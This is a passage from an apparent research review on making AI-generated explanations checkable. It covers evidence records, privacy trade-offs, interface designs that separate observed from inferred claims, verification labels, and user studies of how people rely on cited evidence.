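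The system should also monitor its sources for changes. A link to a web page proves little after the page has changed, so the record should contain the passage itself, the date and a digest of the document. A digest is a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording the source's version, including any correction or retraction, separately from the version of the program that extracted the evidence. Either can change without the other. When a source changes, the system should keep the old explanation unchanged and add a notice, because rewriting the explanation would destroy the evidence of what the user read.

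### What to do when a check fails

A failed check can mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or that the evidence is temporarily unavailable. Wang and colleagues keep these apart, so a contradicted result stays rejected while an unresolved one can proceed once the data return. For both, a team has several possible responses:

| Response | Extra delay | Coverage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
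| Withhold the claim | None | Falls, including for correct claims that the check rejects | The user may not know that something is missing |
| Mark it as unverified | None | Full | The user has to decide what to do with the claim |
| Use a template | Very little | Only claim types with a template and data to fill it | Reliable but less specific |
| Redraft and check again | At least one more model call | Recovers some claims | A false claim may pass on a later attempt |

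A system that withholds results when evidence is missing holds back more acceptable ones when a claim needs several pieces of evidence. If each of four required items is missing independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, or about 19% when *p* is 5% and 59% when *p* is 20%. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with four required observations, the system held back 22.5% and 55.5% of acceptable results at those levels. It released all of them once the data returned. Treating missing data as a pass instead let through 13 and 48 of 200 hazardous results.

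Marking claims keeps them all on the screen, but the marks are only as reliable as the checker. With the checker in the earlier 1,000-sentence example, more than half of the marked sentences would in fact be supported.

Each redraft gives an unsupported claim another chance to pass the checker. If the checker accepts 33% of unsupported sentences and a model writes three unsupported versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, assuming the errors are independent. Moghaddam's repair process would therefore need a limit on attempts, and the record should keep the rejected drafts.

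The best response depends on the type of claim, so the specification should set one for each. For example, marking is a poor choice for a loan refusal, since a label doesn't help an applicant who needs to know the real reason.

### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

The snapshot needed to check an explanation may contain someone's movements, debts or diary entries. EU data protection law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A longer retention period gives users more time to challenge an explanation, but it also increases the amount of data that could be stolen. The EU AI Act sets minimum retention periods for logs only for high-risk systems, so the maker of a sleep tracker has to choose a period and justify it.

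A company can store personal data separately from the rest of the record and delete them sooner. It can then keep the claims, check results and model version, with a note of when it deleted the evidence. An auditor could still see that a check passed but could no longer repeat it. The remaining record may still contain personal data, since the text "You walked at least 2,100 steps" reveals something about its reader. If a user asks for complete deletion, the company must delete the old explanations too.

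A digest kept in place of the data can confirm that a copy from somewhere else is unaltered, but it can't restore the data. It may not hide the data either. A daily step count is usually below 50,000, so a computer could calculate the digest of every count in that range almost instantly and find the match. Using a key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Access controls reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy without requiring deletion. *Discovery Foundation Models* defines auditability as the ability of authorized reviewers to reconstruct important decisions, which doesn't require publishing the evidence. Wang and colleagues specify which fields a reviewer may see, where a calculation may run and how detailed its output may be. With such rules, an auditor's program could recalculate a step count inside the company's system and return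 only "matches" or "does not match". The auditor would learn whether the claim agrees with the stored records without seeing the user's detailed activity data, but couldn't look for unexpected faults in that data.

### Reports from deployed systems

Published accounts of deployed systems are scarce. One of the most detailed is by Neves and colleagues, who describe a system from their own company, Pharmdata, that provides information on medicines in Brazil. Its archive is in operation and holds more than 17,000 documents. It never overwrites an original and gives each file a digest. For one painkiller, it holds five versions of the official leaflet from February 2024 to January 2026, so a reader can see when a warning changed.

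The explanation layers are less mature. A model helps produce "Evidence Packs", each of which contains a question, an answer, the document version and section, known limits, and a named reviewer's decision. A pack can also record what a source leaves out. For example, one notes that the painkiller's leaflet doesn't mention patients with a particular enzyme deficiency, so that nobody mistakes the omission for a sign of safety. The system had 38 reviewed packs covering five medicines, of which 37 were accepted. Its user interface was still a prototype and wasn't fully connected to the data.

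The police-records project that Lin and colleagues work with covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A simple keyword search made its reviews seven times faster, but it missed relevant passages and flagged irrelevant ones. Journalists still often read whole documents to confirm an answer. There appears to be no published figure for any deployed system on how often an auditor who receives a complaint can reconstruct the explanation from the stored record.

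## How should an interface show what is observed, inferred and unknown?

An auditor can spend a day studying a stored record, but most users see only a few lines on a phone. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing those lines into four parts: what the system observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggest, and what nobody can conclude from them.

### A bad night in four parts

Suppose a wristband recorded sleep from 1:10 to 5:50 a.m. after a Tuesday evening, with a gap from 2:00 to 2:40. That makes four hours of recorded sleep. The user averages seven hours, and the app flags any night under six. Their phone was in use until 12:50, about 90 minutes later than usual. Their calendar lists an essay due on Wednesday, and their mood diary is empty. A language model could easily turn this into the following:

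> You had a rough night, with only four hours of sleep instead of your usual seven. You were up late on your phone, and with an essay due on Wednesday, stress may have made it hard to relax. You also woke at around two and took a while to settle. An early night should help you catch up.

In four parts, it might become:

| Part | What the app displays |
|---|---|
| Observed | The wristband recorded 4 hours of sleep between 1:10 and 5:50 a.m., with a 40-minute gap. Your average is 7 hours. Your phone was in use until 12:50 a.m., about 90 minutes later than usual. |
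| Missing | There are no wristband data from 2:00 to 2:40 a.m. If you were asleep then, you slept for 4 hours 40 minutes. |
| Weakly suggested | You may have gone to bed later than usual, because your phone was in use. |
| Cannot be concluded | Why you slept less than usual. |

The second row is the biggest improvement. The paragraph reported a gap in the data as an awakening at two o'clock, and a user who slept through the night could easily have believed it. The four-part version shows the gap and how much it could change the total. The first row also mentions the gap because some people will stop reading there.

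The second version leaves out the story and the advice. It is about as long as the first but harder to read, and someone who opened the app to find out why they slept badly learns that the app can't identify the cause. The app could at least follow the last row with a question, such as "Do you know what kept you up?"

The table deliberately omits the essay. Readers tend to assume that every detail in an explanation is there for a reason, so "You have an essay due on Wednesday" would imply a cause. Likewise, "We can't conclude that you were stressed" would suggest stress to the reader, so the last row gives the open question without a possible answer. If the user asks about stress, the app can reply that it has no data on it.

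The "weakly suggested" row is the easiest to misuse, because a model given a heading will usually write something under it. The specification should therefore list the permitted inferences, such as late phone use as a sign of a late bedtime, and allow the row to be empty.

The layout can also work for claims about a system. For a loan refusal, the observed part would hold the applicant's data and the results of any reruns, and the missing part would list tests the bank did not run. A SHAP estimate that no rerun has confirmed would be a weak suggestion about what would have changed the decision. The last part might hold the question of whether the applicant's district influenced the result through other details.

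### Links and evidence in the same window

Each line also needs a link to its evidence. In most AI search engines, this is a small number that links to another page. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) points out that such a number rarely conveys what evidence the source contains, so readers have to open the page to find out whether it is useful. If that page cites another work for the same fact, they have to search again. The paper proposes citations that readers can expand in steps.

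Checking citations can be tiring even for people who do it as part of their work. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a survey of 203 reviewers of research papers, 47% said that checking citations took substantial mental effort. 35% wanted help finding the exact supporting passage, and 14% wanted easier movement between the paper and its sources, for example with a pop-up card or a sidebar.

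Showing the passage in the same window removes most of that work. Sun gives further reasons for using this design in a fact-checking experiment: nobody could edit or remove the evidence during the study, and participants were less likely to start their own research. The first reason also applies to products that store the passage. Sun names the research tool Consensus and Google Gemini's "Double-check response" as products that keep evidence in the window. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier studies suggest that people often don't open outside links and engage more with evidence in a drop-down.

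The drawback is that the system chooses the excerpt. In the earlier employee handbook example, an excerpt that left out the line about manager approval would seem to confirm the wrong answer. The window should therefore show the surrounding text and offer both the whole stored document, opened at the passage, and a link to the live page. It should also show the source's own words, because in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), model-written explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. The paper suggests that the full document may be the better aid for complex checks.

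Users also want to know what kind of source a link leads to. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (2026), Reinhard, Li and colleagues built a customer-support assistant with seven explanation features and had eight experienced users think aloud as they tried it. The users wanted clickable links and labels that separated internal from external sources. One also asked for text snippets because some answers came from forum posts.

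### PaperTrail's screen

PaperTrail, the system for answering questions about scientific papers, shows the papers' claims beside its answer. The left panel holds the user's task, a list of the papers and a text editor. The middle panel is a chat where the user can click each claim in an answer. The right panel lists the relevant claims from the papers, with their evidence.

When the user clicks a claim in the answer, the rest of the text turns grey except for the evidence the answer gives for that claim. The right panel scrolls to the matching claim from a paper and marks it with a yellow bar. Claims appear on cards below the coverage bar, teal if the answer includes them and red if it omits them. Users can expand or remove cards, and the cards for earlier answers stay available in collapsible sections. Martin-Boyle and colleagues based this design on the well-known rule of showing an overview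 first and details on demand.

The red cards and the coverage bar could both mislead. Red usually signals an error, and an omission often isn't one. A bar that is 90% full could look like an accuracy score, but it measures only completeness. Plain text such as "The answer includes 9 of 10 relevant claims", with a neutral colour for omitted claims, would be harder to misread.

One participant in the study also called the screen "cluttered" on a small laptop, with nested windows that showed only a line or two at a time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that a future version could show only the coverage bar at first and open the cards on request, or use simple links for easy questions and the full display for complex ones. But even an easy question can get a wrong answer, so the full display should always be one click away.

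### Letting the reader change a value

A program can run some explanations, so they can do more than cite evidence. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) pairs a written mathematical proof with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

One example is the theorem that if a whole number *x* is greater than 2, then *x*² − 1 is not prime. The usual proof factors *x*² − 1 into (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), where both factors are greater than 1. The reader can move a slider to 5 and see each step worked out with that value, including 24 = 4 × 6. With the slider at 2, the result is 3 = 1 × 3. The first factor is no longer greater than 1, and 3 is prime, so the reader can see why the theorem excludes 2. The interface flags the steps that fail for the chosen value. Readers can also click part of a step to see which earlier steps it depends on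 and which later ones use it.

The method resembles SymGen's use of field names. A coding agent writes the Lean proof in the same order as the prose, and a second model links the two. A program runs the proof with the reader's value and saves the intermediate results. The second model then writes sentence templates, and the program fills their slots with those results, so no language model does the arithmetic.

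The links between prose and proof are less reliable than the arithmetic. In a check of one proof, the system recovered 19 of 22 dependencies between steps. In another case, the prose factored *n*² − 1 as (*n* + 1)(*n* − 1), while the Lean version substituted *n* = 2*k* + 1. Both arguments can be valid, but the computer did not check the one on the page. This resembles an explanation that is supported but unfaithful. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that the formal backing may give such errors undeserved credibility.

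They suggest that the approach could extend to computer programs, circuit diagrams, tax documents and plans with many constraints, all of which have rules that a program can follow step by step. It would also suit the additive loan score from earlier. If the applicant moves a slider until the debt contributes −1.0 instead of −1.2, the total rises from −0.2 to the pass mark of 0 and the page shows an approval. The slider must run the bank's own software, because a simplified copy would show only where the copy's result changes.

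The sleep app could let the user fill the gap in the night's sleep record. If they select "asleep", the total rises to 4 hours 40 minutes. That is still under the six-hour limit, so the gap can't have caused the flag. But the app has no formula that connects stress to this person's sleep, so a slider for stress would make a guess look like a calculation. Changing an input to a neural network gives a new output but no readable steps, so the interface can show that the result changed but not which step failed.

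### Explanations for different kinds of uncertainty

An interface that showed all of these displays at once would be unusable. Testers in the study by Reinhard and colleagues complained of too much text, and some wanted "explanations for the explanations". They preferred features they could open when needed.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose choosing an explanation based on what the user is unsure about. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, explains causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. One graph shows how private tutoring affects test scores, partly by changing students' sleep and anxiety. The system records the graph's relations, directions, values and limits in a shared list of facts, called a ledger, and uses it to write a direct text about the variables and a story with fictional characters. It then applies fixed rules to check both texts for wrong numbers,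 wrong directions and unsupported causal claims.

Researchers watched and interviewed 24 people who could switch freely between the graph, the direct text and the story. Most began with the graph and its numbers, and turned to the texts when they got stuck. One participant didn't understand why, in a model of rice farming, leaf area was connected to "lodging" (the crop falling over). The story helped because it described how larger leaves make the plants more likely to fall. Others went to the direct text to find out whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. Seven participants found the characters and plot distracting.

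| What the user is unsure about | What the interface should offer |
|---|---|
| The direction of an effect, or the conditions under which it holds | A short, searchable direct text |
| An unfamiliar term, or why two things are connected | A story that describes the process |
| Several effects that push in opposite directions | A view that holds the other variables fixed, or a trend line |
| A conflict with the user's own experience | Links to the relation, value and data source |

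The system could infer from repeated viewing, hovering or follow-up questions that someone is stuck, but Deng and colleagues would let the user decide whether to open an explanation. That seems wise, since the cursor may also rest on a sentence while the user is away from the screen. They present their account of how people choose between explanations as propositions that still need testing.

Deng and colleagues also want every explanation to link to a relation in the graph, its current value, the model's limits and the data source, and they want fictional characters to be clearly marked. A reader who doubts a sentence in a story can then use these links to check the evidence behind it.

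Such links show only that the model contains a relation. CoNS-Explorer starts from graphs that people have reviewed, but a sleep app has no reviewed graph of one user's life. Even strong evidence that late screen use generally shortens sleep wouldn't show that it shortened the user's sleep on Tuesday. Marking the characters as fictional doesn't help either when the main character is the user.

### When the user disagrees

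The user may know what happened during the gap. Zhu and colleagues want users to be able to correct or annotate an explanation, but they don't specify what the system should do with the correction. Nobody can later check the original claim if the app overwrites the sensor data, but the app may repeat the mistake the next morning if it ignores the correction.

The safest approach is to store the correction as a separate record, with the user as its source:

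```json
{
  "correction": "co-3107",
  "about": {"explanation": "ex-20431", "claim": "night_gap"},
  "source": "user",
  "written": "2026-10-07T08:15:40Z",
  "entry": "typed",
  "text": "I was up with the baby from 2:00 to 2:40"
}
```

The app can then display "The wristband recorded 4 hours of sleep. You reported being awake during the gap." Each statement is grounded in its own source, and the wristband data remain unchanged. The old explanation should stay in the archive, with a link to the correction.

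The claims an app can base on a user's correction depend on the correction's content. A person is a good source on whether they were up with a baby but a weaker one on exactly how many minutes they slept, so if their figure differs from the wristband's, the app should show both. If they write "It was the coffee", the app can later display "You thought coffee kept you awake", but not "Coffee kept you awake", which would still be an unsupported causal claim. If they write "I wasn't stressed", the app should withdraw any suggestion of stress and not repeat it.

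The "entry" field is there because a tap is weaker evidence than a typed sentence. If the app asks "Was it stress?" and a tired user taps "Yes", the idea came from the app. If the app stores that tap as a finding, it may report after a few weeks that stress is a common cause of the user's bad nights, based mainly on its own suggestions. An open question, such as "Do you know what kept you up?", reduces this risk. If the app does suggest an answer, the record should include the exact question.

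A loan applicant needs more than a comment box to dispute a decision. If they report that their debt is €8,000, not €18,000, the bank should mark the figure as disputed, check it against documents and rerun the decision with the corrected value. If they dispute the stated reason, the bank has to show the result of a test on its decision software or have someone review the case, because correcting the data won't settle the matter.

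### What a verification mark covers

A tick is the shortest way to show that a program has checked something, but it doesn't show what the program checked. In the earlier example, "Growth fell to 5.7% in 2024", the figure was marked but the sentence was false. A misreading could do more harm in "We refused the loan because your debt is €18,000 ✓". The tick covers only the figure, but the applicant will probably think the bank has also verified that the debt was the reason for the refusal.

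Labels can also change how people read unlabelled text. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people judged claims, some of them illustrated with AI-generated images. Labelling those images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated, but people also dismissed more of the true ones, and they believed more false claims that involved no AI. Those labels were warnings rather than marks of approval, so the parallel is loose. Still, if half the sentences in an explanation have ticks, readers may well doubt the other half, including correct sentences that no program could check.

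A confidence score can have the same effect as a tick. The assistant built by Reinhard and colleagues displayed one, and some testers worried that high values would encourage blind trust. Several suggested showing the score only when the system is uncertain, but users could then take a missing score as a guarantee. The score was also weakly grounded, because it was derived from cosine similarity but presented as confidence that the answer was correct. The label "Similarity to source: 0.87" would have been accurate, but few customers would know how to use it.

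The simplest remedy is to replace "verified" with a description of the check:

| What the system did | Wording that stays within the evidence |
|---|---|
| Compared a figure with a record | "5.7% matches the World Bank figure for 2024" |
| Copied a quotation from a document | "Exact copy from the employee handbook, with the next line" |
| Had a model judge whether a passage supports a claim | "An automated check found support in this passage" |
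| Reran a decision with one input changed | "With a typical debt and nothing else changed, the result was approval" |

The interface can underline only the words that the program checked, such as "5.7%" but not "fell". It can also put a checked figure and an unchecked reason in separate sentences. For example, it can mark "Your application lists a debt of €18,000" as checked, but the reason for the refusal then needs a sentence with its own evidence. The interface also needs a separate label for checks that didn't run. If it shows only failed checks, a page will appear to have no errors whenever the checker is down.

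*Verified, not generated* (2026) studied AI-written course materials with a label showing that an expert had checked them. Students trusted the label largely because they knew the tutor who had done the checking. The paper warns that the label could stay in use even after the checking had become hasty, for example because there was more material to check. It proposes recording what was checked, by whom and when. In an explanation interface, clicking a similar label could open that record, and the label should disappear when the source or the labelled sentence changes.

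A team can test its marks before release by showing people the sentence "Growth fell to 5.7% in 2024" with "5.7%" marked and asking which words the program checked. If many people include "fell", the mark needs a different design.

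## Do people use the evidence, and do they judge better with it?

An evidence display can change what people think of a system without changing what they do with its output, so user studies need to measure four things separately. *Trust* is how willing people say they are to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how much of the output people actually use. *Accuracy* here means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. Accepting wrong output is called overreliance. *Effort* is the time and mental work that checking takes. Lower trust or reliance isn't always an improvement, since someone who rejects all the output also loses the correct answers.

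### How often do people open the evidence?

Most people don't open evidence that is behind a link. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people answers with links to sources. Warren and colleagues report that these participants clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. In an earlier experiment with health questions, the rate was about 7%. In a 2026 survey for the Association of Online Publishers, 26% of UK chatbot users reportedly said they click source links, but the survey did not count actual clicks.

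Warren and colleagues found much higher rates when the evidence was in the same window. They recruited 208 crowdworkers, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model with 14 billion parameters predicted "true" or "false" and gave a certainty score. Participants could click to open two short documents, and had five minutes to choose between using the prediction and doing more research.

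The participants were in three groups. The first saw an explanation of the verdict, the second saw an explanation of the model's certainty written with the CLUE method, and the third saw an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the score.

Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than the explanation (51.8%) or the model's verdict (41.1%).

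The written explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. A fluent explanation can reduce checking even when the evidence is one click away, which is a problem if the explanation misrepresents the document.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in a product. The instructions described the documents and how to open them, participants practised on an example, and their only task was to decide whether to rely on the system. In a pilot with no time limit, people concentrated so much on the documents that they largely ignored the model. The researchers then added the time limit and asked participants whether to use the prediction instead of whether the claim was true.

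### Do they reject the system's wrong answers?

Half of the model's predictions were wrong. Participants used 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of choices that were appropriate, meaning that the participant used a correct prediction or asked for more research on a wrong one.

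| Group | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | Appropriate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |
| Explanation of verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 68.9% |

Someone who accepted every prediction would make an appropriate choice 50% of the time. Accuracy in the three groups differed by at most about 1.3 percentage points, so the explanations made almost no difference on this measure. People still found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare verdict, which suggests that an explanation can get good ratings without improving decisions.

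Participants accepted more than a third of the wrong predictions even though nearly all of them opened documents. For example, the study materials, which Sun reprints, include the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", which the model wrongly predicted to be true, with 73% certainty. One of the documents, from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags, contains the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". A careful reader could reject the prediction from that phrase alone, but it is in the middle of a long passage about how much plastic most tea bags release.

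The certainty score may have made matters worse. The researchers chose claims on which the model was right equally often at high and low certainty, so the score was no guide to whether a prediction was correct. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A real system's score may be more informative, but this result is a good reason to test a score before displaying it.

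The researchers withheld the names of the sources, so some participants also judged the evidence by its format and language. Some treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics. Omitting the source from an interface therefore makes a passage harder to assess, even though it is easier to read.

The paper suggests that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the system's output successfully, but the experiment can't establish this because every group had the documents. It would need a group without them to show how much they affected the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted.

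Kim and colleagues provide the closest comparison. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues' summary of that work, explanations made people rely more on answers, whether correct or incorrect, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also helped people notice unreliable answers.

Sources helped even though few people opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the names of credible sources may have helped more than their contents. The researchers had also checked that the linked pages were accurate and of high quality, but a live search engine's results come with no such guarantee. A recognizable name could reassure people just as much when the page behind it doesn't support the answer.

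Making explanations conversational doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational explanation assistant with a dashboard of explanations. Warren and colleagues cite it as one of the studies that link natural-language explanations to overreliance. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, neither kind of explanation significantly increased people's use of wrong predictions. They suggest this is because their explanations quoted the evidence, which made mistakes easier to spot.

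### Do links help people find errors?

SymGen links each number in a text to the data field it came from. To test whether these links help people check a text, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each four summaries of basketball games. Two of the summaries had links, and all four appeared beside the full table of statistics. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing one wrong number. Participants decided whether the text agreed with the table and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

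With links, participants took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. They also found the task easier (4.14 out of 5, against 3.63) and were slightly more confident in their answers (4.63 against 4.44). But they were equally likely to find the errors with and without links.

Links should have made the errors easy to spot. The researchers created each error by replacing a reference with another whose value differed by no more than two. In the practice example, the text said a player had scored 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the "38" showed that it was the team's three-point shooting percentage. A link is especially helpful for this kind of error because the label it shows doesn't fit the sentence.

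With about 120 judgements per version, the study could easily have missed a difference in accuracy of several percentage points in either direction. People may also have had little room to improve, since they had a short text, a complete table and a reward for correct judgements. The time saved could still matter for accuracy in a workplace, where someone with an hour could check about 30 summaries with links and 24 without.

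The comparison is also a good model for testing evidence displays. Everyone had the same evidence and the researchers knew which texts were wrong, so they could measure the speed and accuracy of people's checking separately.

### Less trust, but the same edits

PaperTrail, which compares the claims in an answer with those in scientific papers, made people more sceptical but apparently didn't change how they used the text.

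Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 unpaid volunteers, all researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant used both PaperTrail and a simpler interface, in random order. The simpler interface showed the exact source text when a participant clicked a highlighted sentence in an answer. Both interfaces offered evidence in the same window, so the study tests only whether more detail helps.

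Participants edited two drafts written by a language model, with a suggested limit of about 20 minutes for each. The first was a 300-word comparison of four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants could question a model about the papers as they worked.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
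| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.26 | 12.47 | .137 |

Trust and usability fell, and none of the other differences was statistically significant. Participants clicked more often with PaperTrail, but click counts varied so much between people that the difference could be chance. Extra clicks can come from confusion as well as checking.

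The study doesn't establish how much trust the model deserved, so it is hard to say whether the fall in trust was good or bad. Trust may also have fallen partly because PaperTrail wrongly labelled some sound claims as unsupported.

Distrust may not lead people to check the evidence either. In the fact-checking experiment, people with less trust in the system used the evidence somewhat more often (*r* = −0.29), but trust explained only about 8% of the variation. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so finding errors may have lowered their trust. The paper also reports a positive overall correlation between trust and reliance (0.425) but negative correlations within all three groups. This is very hard to reconcile with how similar the groups' average trust and reliance were, and one set of figures may have the wrong sign.

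### What the reliance score misses

The PaperTrail study measures reliance by how little of the draft a participant changed. A program removes common words such as "the", keeps negations such as "not", and reduces the remaining words to their basic forms. It then counts how many additions, deletions and substitutions would turn the draft into the final text:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits) / (number of words in the longer text)

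A score of 1 means the participant changed none of the words that remain after common ones are removed. Suppose a draft has 160 such words. If one participant corrects the number of people a base houses from 50 to 36 and changes nothing else, the score is 1 − 1/160, or 0.994. If another rewrites 43 words for style but leaves the error, the score is 1 − 43/160, or 0.73. By this score, the first participant appears to rely on the model more, despite having made the better judgement.

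Someone who checks every sentence and finds no mistakes gets the same score of 1 as someone who never checks. One participant, for example, made no edits but asked the model questions to verify its responses. Others may have left the text unedited because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any problem.

People changed about as much text with both interfaces, but nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, so we don't know whether people judged the drafts better with PaperTrail. PaperTrail users may have removed more unsupported claims with the same number of edits, or they may have removed sound claims because of false warnings. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend that experts assess the texts in future without knowing which interface produced them.

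The sample also limits the conclusions, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface, some had entered gibberish, and some had reported that delays kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers made these decisions without looking at the main results, which reduces the risk of bias. But the remaining participants were probably more diligent and had a faster system than the full group, so the study describes what happens when people make an effort and the software works reasonably well.

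With 26 people, an effect had to be fairly large, about 0.57 standard deviations of the differences between interfaces, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison could easily have missed a small change in reliance.

The researchers also note that trust and reliance were correlated when people used the simpler interface (0.57) but not when they used PaperTrail (0.06). They suggest that the detailed evidence weakened the link between general trust and behaviour. However, they calculated 66 correlations for each interface from the same 26 people, so some were bound to look notable by chance.

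### Do people not check, or is checking too expensive?

Evidence displays may fail because people don't check the evidence. This fits the low click rates on links and the finding that people's edits didn't change with PaperTrail. If so, better displays will mainly make people feel they have verified something, and a team should spend its money on preventing ungrounded claims.

Another reading is that people check when it takes little effort and when mistakes matter. The fact-checkers had two short documents in the same window, and most opened them. The basketball readers had links and a bonus, and finished sooner. PaperTrail users had four papers of 11 to 16 pages and a cluttered screen, and they waited about 90 seconds for answers to their own questions. More than half of them mentioned time pressure, including one who wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".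 They also had little at stake, since the drafts were only for the study.

The second reading fits better on the effort of checking, but the evidence on stakes is much weaker. Warren and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may have seemed more important to participants than ordinary questions, but people clicked on sources only about 7% of the time for health questions, which should matter more to them. None of the studies varied only the stakes.

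Neither interpretation explains why people accepted a third of the wrong predictions after opening the evidence. They may have read too quickly, misunderstood the passage or given too much weight to the certainty score. So an interface has to help people see how a passage relates to the claim, as well as make the evidence easy to open. For the tea bag claim, it could highlight "not all tea bags" beside the word "All".

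### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An experiment on the effort of checking evidence would give everyone the same answers, some of them wrong. One group would get no evidence, another would get links to outside pages, and a third would get the same pages as text in the window. Half of each group would also earn a bonus for good decisions and lose money for accepting wrong answers.

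If people don't check the evidence, all three groups should accept about the same number of wrong answers, whatever the reward. If the effort of checking matters, the group with evidence in the window should accept the fewest. If the stakes matter too, the reward should increase checking, most of all where checking is easy.

A fourth group should see the documents already open on the screen. If they still accept about a third of the wrong answers, the difficulty is understanding the evidence rather than opening it. Eye tracking could show whether they read the decisive sentence.

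Such a study needs more people than PaperTrail's did. Suppose people who see no evidence accept 50% of wrong answers, and people who see evidence accept 36%. Researchers would need about 190 independent decisions on wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One person can make several of these decisions, but they will resemble each other, so four decisions from one person provide less information than four from different people.

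For editing tasks, researchers can plant known errors in the drafts, such as a wrong number, an unsupported causal claim or a missing caveat. They can count how many errors each participant fixes and how many correct statements that participant damages. Some of the interface's warnings should be false, to test whether people delete sound claims when the tool flags them, which would mean it isn't improving their judgement. Participants should also work on papers from their own field over several weeks, using an interface that answers quickly, to show whether they learn to check faster or stop checking.

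In the PaperTrail, SymGen and fact-checking studies, participants judged whether documents or data supported a statement. None of the studies tested whether people could recognize an unfaithful reason.

A loan experiment could test this. Participants would read that an application was refused because of high debt, although the software had used the applicant's postcode. One group would get the applicant's file, which confirms the debt. Another would get the file and the results of two reruns, in which a typical debt left the decision unchanged but a different postcode changed it. Both groups would say whether debt was the reason for the refusal. If most of the first group say yes, a link to accurate evidence has made a false explanation more convincing.
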